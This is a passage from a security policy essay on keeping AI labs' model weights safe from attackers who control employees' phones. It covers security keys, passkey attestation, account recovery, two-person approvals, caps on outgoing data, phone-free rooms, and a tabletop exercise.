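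RAND's SL2 calls for a new touch of the security key for every sensitive action, or at least for any action more than about a minute after the last touch. This limits what an intruder can do with an open session. It doesn't stop malware on the employee's computer, which can submit its own request when the employee expects to touch the key.

Many security keys also work with phones, and an employee who logs in that way creates a session on the phone that an implant can steal. The lab should therefore refuse access to weights from any phone, even when the employee uses a security key. It also has to remove older login methods, because an intruder will choose to log in with a texted code if the login page still offers one.

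Passkeys need similar care. SL2 specifies "FIDO authentication/hardware security keys", and passkeys are also based on FIDO standards, so a lab could read this as permission to keep a passkey on a phone. An employee can use such a passkey to log in on a laptop by scanning a code on its screen with the phone, so the laptop login also depends on the phone.

A lab's server can check a marker called Backup Eligible to tell whether a passkey can sync or is bound to one device. NIST says services may use this marker to restrict syncable passkeys. Another marker shows whether a passkey has already synced, but it is less useful because a passkey that hasn't synced yet could still do so later. Dishonest software could also set either marker falsely, so the lab should ask for attestation, a statement signed by the manufacturer that identifies the kind of device holding the key. NIST recommends attestation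 for US federal agencies' own staff, where their platforms support it.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set three levels of assurance for logins to government systems, and synced passkeys can reach the middle one. The highest level requires keys that cannot be copied. A passkey fixed to a phone could meet that condition, but an intruder who controls the phone could still use it to log in. A lab should therefore accept only passkeys fixed to a security key or to a computer it manages.

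### Sessions and account recovery

A lab can make stolen session tokens much less useful by tying each session to a managed computer. The computer creates a private key in its security chip, and the server regularly checks that the computer still has that key. A token copied to another machine soon stops working.

At LastPass, binding the session to one device would have made the stolen cookie useless on the attackers' own machines. But the attackers also controlled the engineer's home computer and could have used the session from there, so the server should also accept only company computers. Attackers could still compromise one of those, as they did with a company laptop at the start of the first LastPass intrusion.

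Phones and laptops are also connected in ways that a login policy may not cover. If an employee signs in to a personal Apple or Google account on a work laptop, passwords may sync between the laptop and the employee's phone. On Apple devices, text copied on one can also be pasted on the other. The lab should block personal accounts on computers that can reach the weights and stop people from charging phones from those computers. RAND's SL3 includes disabling USB ports for devices that the lab has not approved.

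Account recovery can bypass all of these protections. If an employee who loses a security key can regain access with a text message or a call from a known number, an intruder who controls the phone can get in the same way by claiming to have lost the key. The cloud provider runs a separate recovery process for passkeys synced to the phone, and NIST lists that process as a potential weakness.

RAND's SL5 allows no recovery for keys that protect the weights, so if staff lose such a key, they permanently lose the data it protects. This is reasonable for an extra copy of the weights, but it would be harsh for an engineer's everyday account. A lab could instead give each person two security keys and keep one in an office safe. Anyone who lost both would have to prove their identity in person to two members of staff. An employee who loses a key while travelling might be unable to work for a day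 or two, but protecting access to the weights justifies that delay.

The people who run the recovery process need the same protection. Experts told RAND that some staff, such as those in legal or operations teams, have emergency access to all the relevant encryption keys, even where everyone else faces several layers of control. An intruder who can't get into an engineer's account may find it easier to target the administrator who can reset it.

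### Two approvals and the number of people

Nobody has measured the risk, but suppose each person with access has a 1% chance per year of having their phone compromised, independently of the others. The chance of at least one compromise in a year is then about 87% with 200 people (1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>) and about 18% with 20.

A lab can require two people to approve any sensitive action, so that one compromised phone is not enough. If both approve by phone, the same assumptions give these results:

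| People with access | At least one phone compromised in a year | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 60% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |

Cutting the number of people with access from 200 to 20 makes it about five times less likely that at least one phone is compromised, and about 35 times less likely that at least two are. A two-person rule therefore protects a small group much better than a large one. The figures for two phones slightly overstate the danger, because the compromises might happen months apart or come from different attackers.

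The worse assumption is that phones are infected independently. Triangulation infected the phones of dozens of colleagues, because an exploit chain that works on one iPhone usually works on others with the same software. Suppose instead that, in 2% of years, someone attacks the lab with a chain that infects half of its phones. Each person's yearly risk is still 1%, and the chance of any infection falls from 87% to about 2%. But the chance that two particular approvers are both infected, which could defeat a two-person rule, rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200.

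Giving one approver an iPhone and the other an Android phone would help a little, but a well-equipped state may have an exploit chain for each. Having both approve with security keys on managed computers is much better, because two infected phones then provide no approvals. The computers could still share a flaw. Thiergart and colleagues address a similar problem in the links between data centres by requiring encryption devices from two suppliers, and a lab could give its approvers different kinds of computer for the same reason.

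RAND's SL3 requires two approvals for changes to sensitive code, with no way to bypass the check through an emergency option or by editing files directly. SL4 also requires at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the code that guards the weights and putting it into effect. RAND's reason for the delay applies to phone attacks, since without it an attacker who had taken over several employees' devices could propose and approve a malicious change overnight.

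The delay helps only if someone reads the change. Two busy colleagues who approve each other's requests without looking provide one check at most, and an intruder who has read their messages will know they do this.

RAND also suggests caps on how many people have each kind of access. At SL3, up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 could make copies. The number of people with access was among the most disputed points. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless it falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The calculation above supports a limit in the low tens wherever approvals still depend on phones. Where they don't, the case for that limit depends more on the risk from insiders such as Peter Williams and from infected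 computers.

### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights, unlike passwords or ideas, are too large to be stolen unnoticed. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the policy institute IAPS, calls them "uniquely defensible" for this reason. A lab can limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold the weights, so that even an intruder with a valid login and two approvals needs a long time to copy them.

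The table assumes a 2-terabyte model stored at 16 bits per weight. It also includes a 500-gigabyte copy, because RAND warns that thieves might copy only 4 bits of each weight and still get a model that performs well. The two speeds are also assumptions, and the yearly cap is RAND's example for SL4.

| Cap on outgoing data | Full copy, 2 terabytes | Reduced copy, 500 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
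| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 5.8 days |
| 5% of the model's size per year | 20 years | 5 years |

At 100 megabytes a second, a theft could begin after staff go home and finish before they return. At 1 megabyte a second, the security team has days to notice, but only if it is monitoring transfers. Amazon's alert about the LastPass intruders took 18 days to reach LastPass's security team. At the slower speed, the same delay would leave about five days to stop the theft of a full copy, but the theft of the reduced copy would have finished almost two weeks earlier.

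At SL4, RAND recommends enforcing the cap in hardware, for example with a cable that cannot carry data faster than the cap allows. An intruder with a stolen administrator login could raise a limit set in software but could not remotely increase the cable's capacity.

A cap for each person can fail when an attacker has many accounts. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each take out 1 gigabyte a month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. One compromised account would need more than 40 years to extract the reduced copy, but all 50 could extract 600 gigabytes in a year, enough for the whole copy. RAND also suggests keeping the total below 1% of the model's size per year, or 20 gigabytes here. Fifty full quotas would come to 30 times that, so the limit on the total has to take priority. The same problem arises if a lab keeps the weights at 20 sites and lets each release 5% a year,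 because an intruder could take a different 5% from each.

Caps can interfere with legitimate work. RAND describes a heated debate in which some experts thought caps were very useful and had little effect on that work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to it. Both can be right, because the effect of a cap depends on what the lab is doing. Under the 5% cap, each site could send out about 3 kilobytes, or roughly 500 words of text, per second. That might be enough for a research team that mostly needs short results, but not for a public chatbot with millions of users.

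Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a lab whose models do research internally, where this matters less. They suggest sending out only the results people need, without the long reasoning a model writes before it answers. Under their draft, larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. This creates another risk, since Williams stole Trenchant's tools on a hard drive. A cap therefore also needs a two-person rule for physical media.

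Even strict caps on data transfer do not protect research secrets, because a description of a training method might fit into a few kilobytes. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these secrets.

### Phones out of sensitive rooms

If employees leave their phones outside a meeting, implants on those phones cannot record it. This is the only control in this section that protects what people say, and it works whatever the phone or exploit.

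RAND's SL4 bans phones and other digital devices from the area around the systems that hold the weights. Thiergart and colleagues go much further with "Red Zones", which are enclosed, sound-insulated rooms with no windows unless safety rules require them. Any computer that can reach protected information over the network has to be inside a Red Zone, whether it is in an office or a data centre. Everything inside is connected by cable, and the rooms contain no cameras, microphones or video-conferencing equipment. People enter through two interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people have to be present at all times.

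Most labs could start with something simpler, such as lockers outside a few meeting rooms. The lockers should be out of earshot, since an infected phone in a corridor can still record people who keep talking after the meeting. The phone ban also has to cover watches, earphones and personal laptops. It wouldn't stop someone from planting a device, as prosecutors say an OpenAI engineer did, so the lab has to search the rooms too. It also doesn't help when colleagues discuss the same subject over dinner with their phones on the table.

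Employees would also be harder to reach, which matters to anyone with a sick child or responsibility for a failing system. A landline outside the room and someone to take messages would solve most of this. Red Zones would be a bigger burden, because many researchers could not do their main work from home or an ordinary desk.

### Costs, and what phones can still do

Security keys are cheap. At an assumed $50 each, two for every employee at a lab with 2,000 staff would cost $200,000. The other controls mostly slow work down and make it less flexible. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work needs full access to the weights, so researchers would have to rebuild some of their tools. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their limits might make training one model across several distant sites infeasible. A competitor that ignored these rules could move faster,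 though it might lose that advantage if someone stole its model.

A lab that bans phones from everything may become less secure. Staff who find the rules unbearable will look for ways around them, for example by photographing a screen to read at home. NIST similarly says that, for public services, strict demands on passkeys are likely to push users towards weaker methods such as text messages. For accounts that can't lead to the weights or to research secrets, such as those for the canteen or travel booking, a synced passkey on a phone is a good choice and much safer than a password.

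Phones are also the best way to reach people in an emergency. An alert can tell an engineer to go to a managed computer without describing the problem. The lab can also let employees use their phones to block suspicious requests or freeze accounts, but never to approve requests or unfreeze accounts. An intruder could then use a compromised phone to cause delays, but this would not help them steal anything.

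The lab could also send a message to the employee's phone whenever someone adds a security key to the employee's account. An implant might hide the message, so a colleague should receive a copy. If the message gets through, it may reveal an intruder who came in by another route.

If a lab can't do everything at once, it should start with security keys, in-person account recovery and a ban on accessing the weights from phones. These are cheap and remove the direct routes from a phone to the weights. A cap on outgoing data should come next, because it also helps against insiders and infected laptops. Red Zones take years to build, so a lab that expects to need them has to begin planning long before it is sure it will.

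### A tabletop test

For SL3, RAND recommends giving an outside team of expert attackers an employee's credentials to see what a malicious insider could do. A lab can run a cheaper exercise in an afternoon by having a team talk through what an attacker could do with a hypothetical infected phone. The exercise needs people who know the login systems, the weight storage and the help desk, and one person to keep time.

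1. Choose a real engineer who can reach the weights. With their consent, list every account, passkey, authenticator and open session on their phone. Use the phone itself for this and not the policy documents, because the purpose is to find what the policy missed. Nobody needs to read private messages.

2. Give the attacking team everything on the list, plus 30 days of imaginary recordings and messages. Assume that no security product raises an alarm.

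3. Let the team describe each route to the weights, then try the promising ones on a test account. It should ring the real help desk, claim to have lost both security keys and ask for a reset. It should also try to add a new passkey and to open a copied session on another computer. The lab fails this round if any route reaches the weights. "We would notice" does not count as a defence here.

4. Add the phone of the colleague who usually approves this engineer's requests, then the phone of an administrator who can reset logins. A lab that passes with one phone may fail with two, and it should record which pairs of people are enough.

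5. Suppose that the attackers get in anyway and start copying. Work out how long a reduced copy would take at the real limit on outgoing data. Then send a test alert on a Friday evening, without warning the people on duty, and time how long it takes until someone with the authority to cut the connection does so. If the copy would finish first, the limit is too high or the response is too slow.

6. Replace the phone and ask what the attackers can still use. The team should check for passkeys they added, codes they can still calculate and sessions that nobody ended. Each item needs a named person to fix it and a date, and the lab should repeat the test with a different engineer once they have finished.
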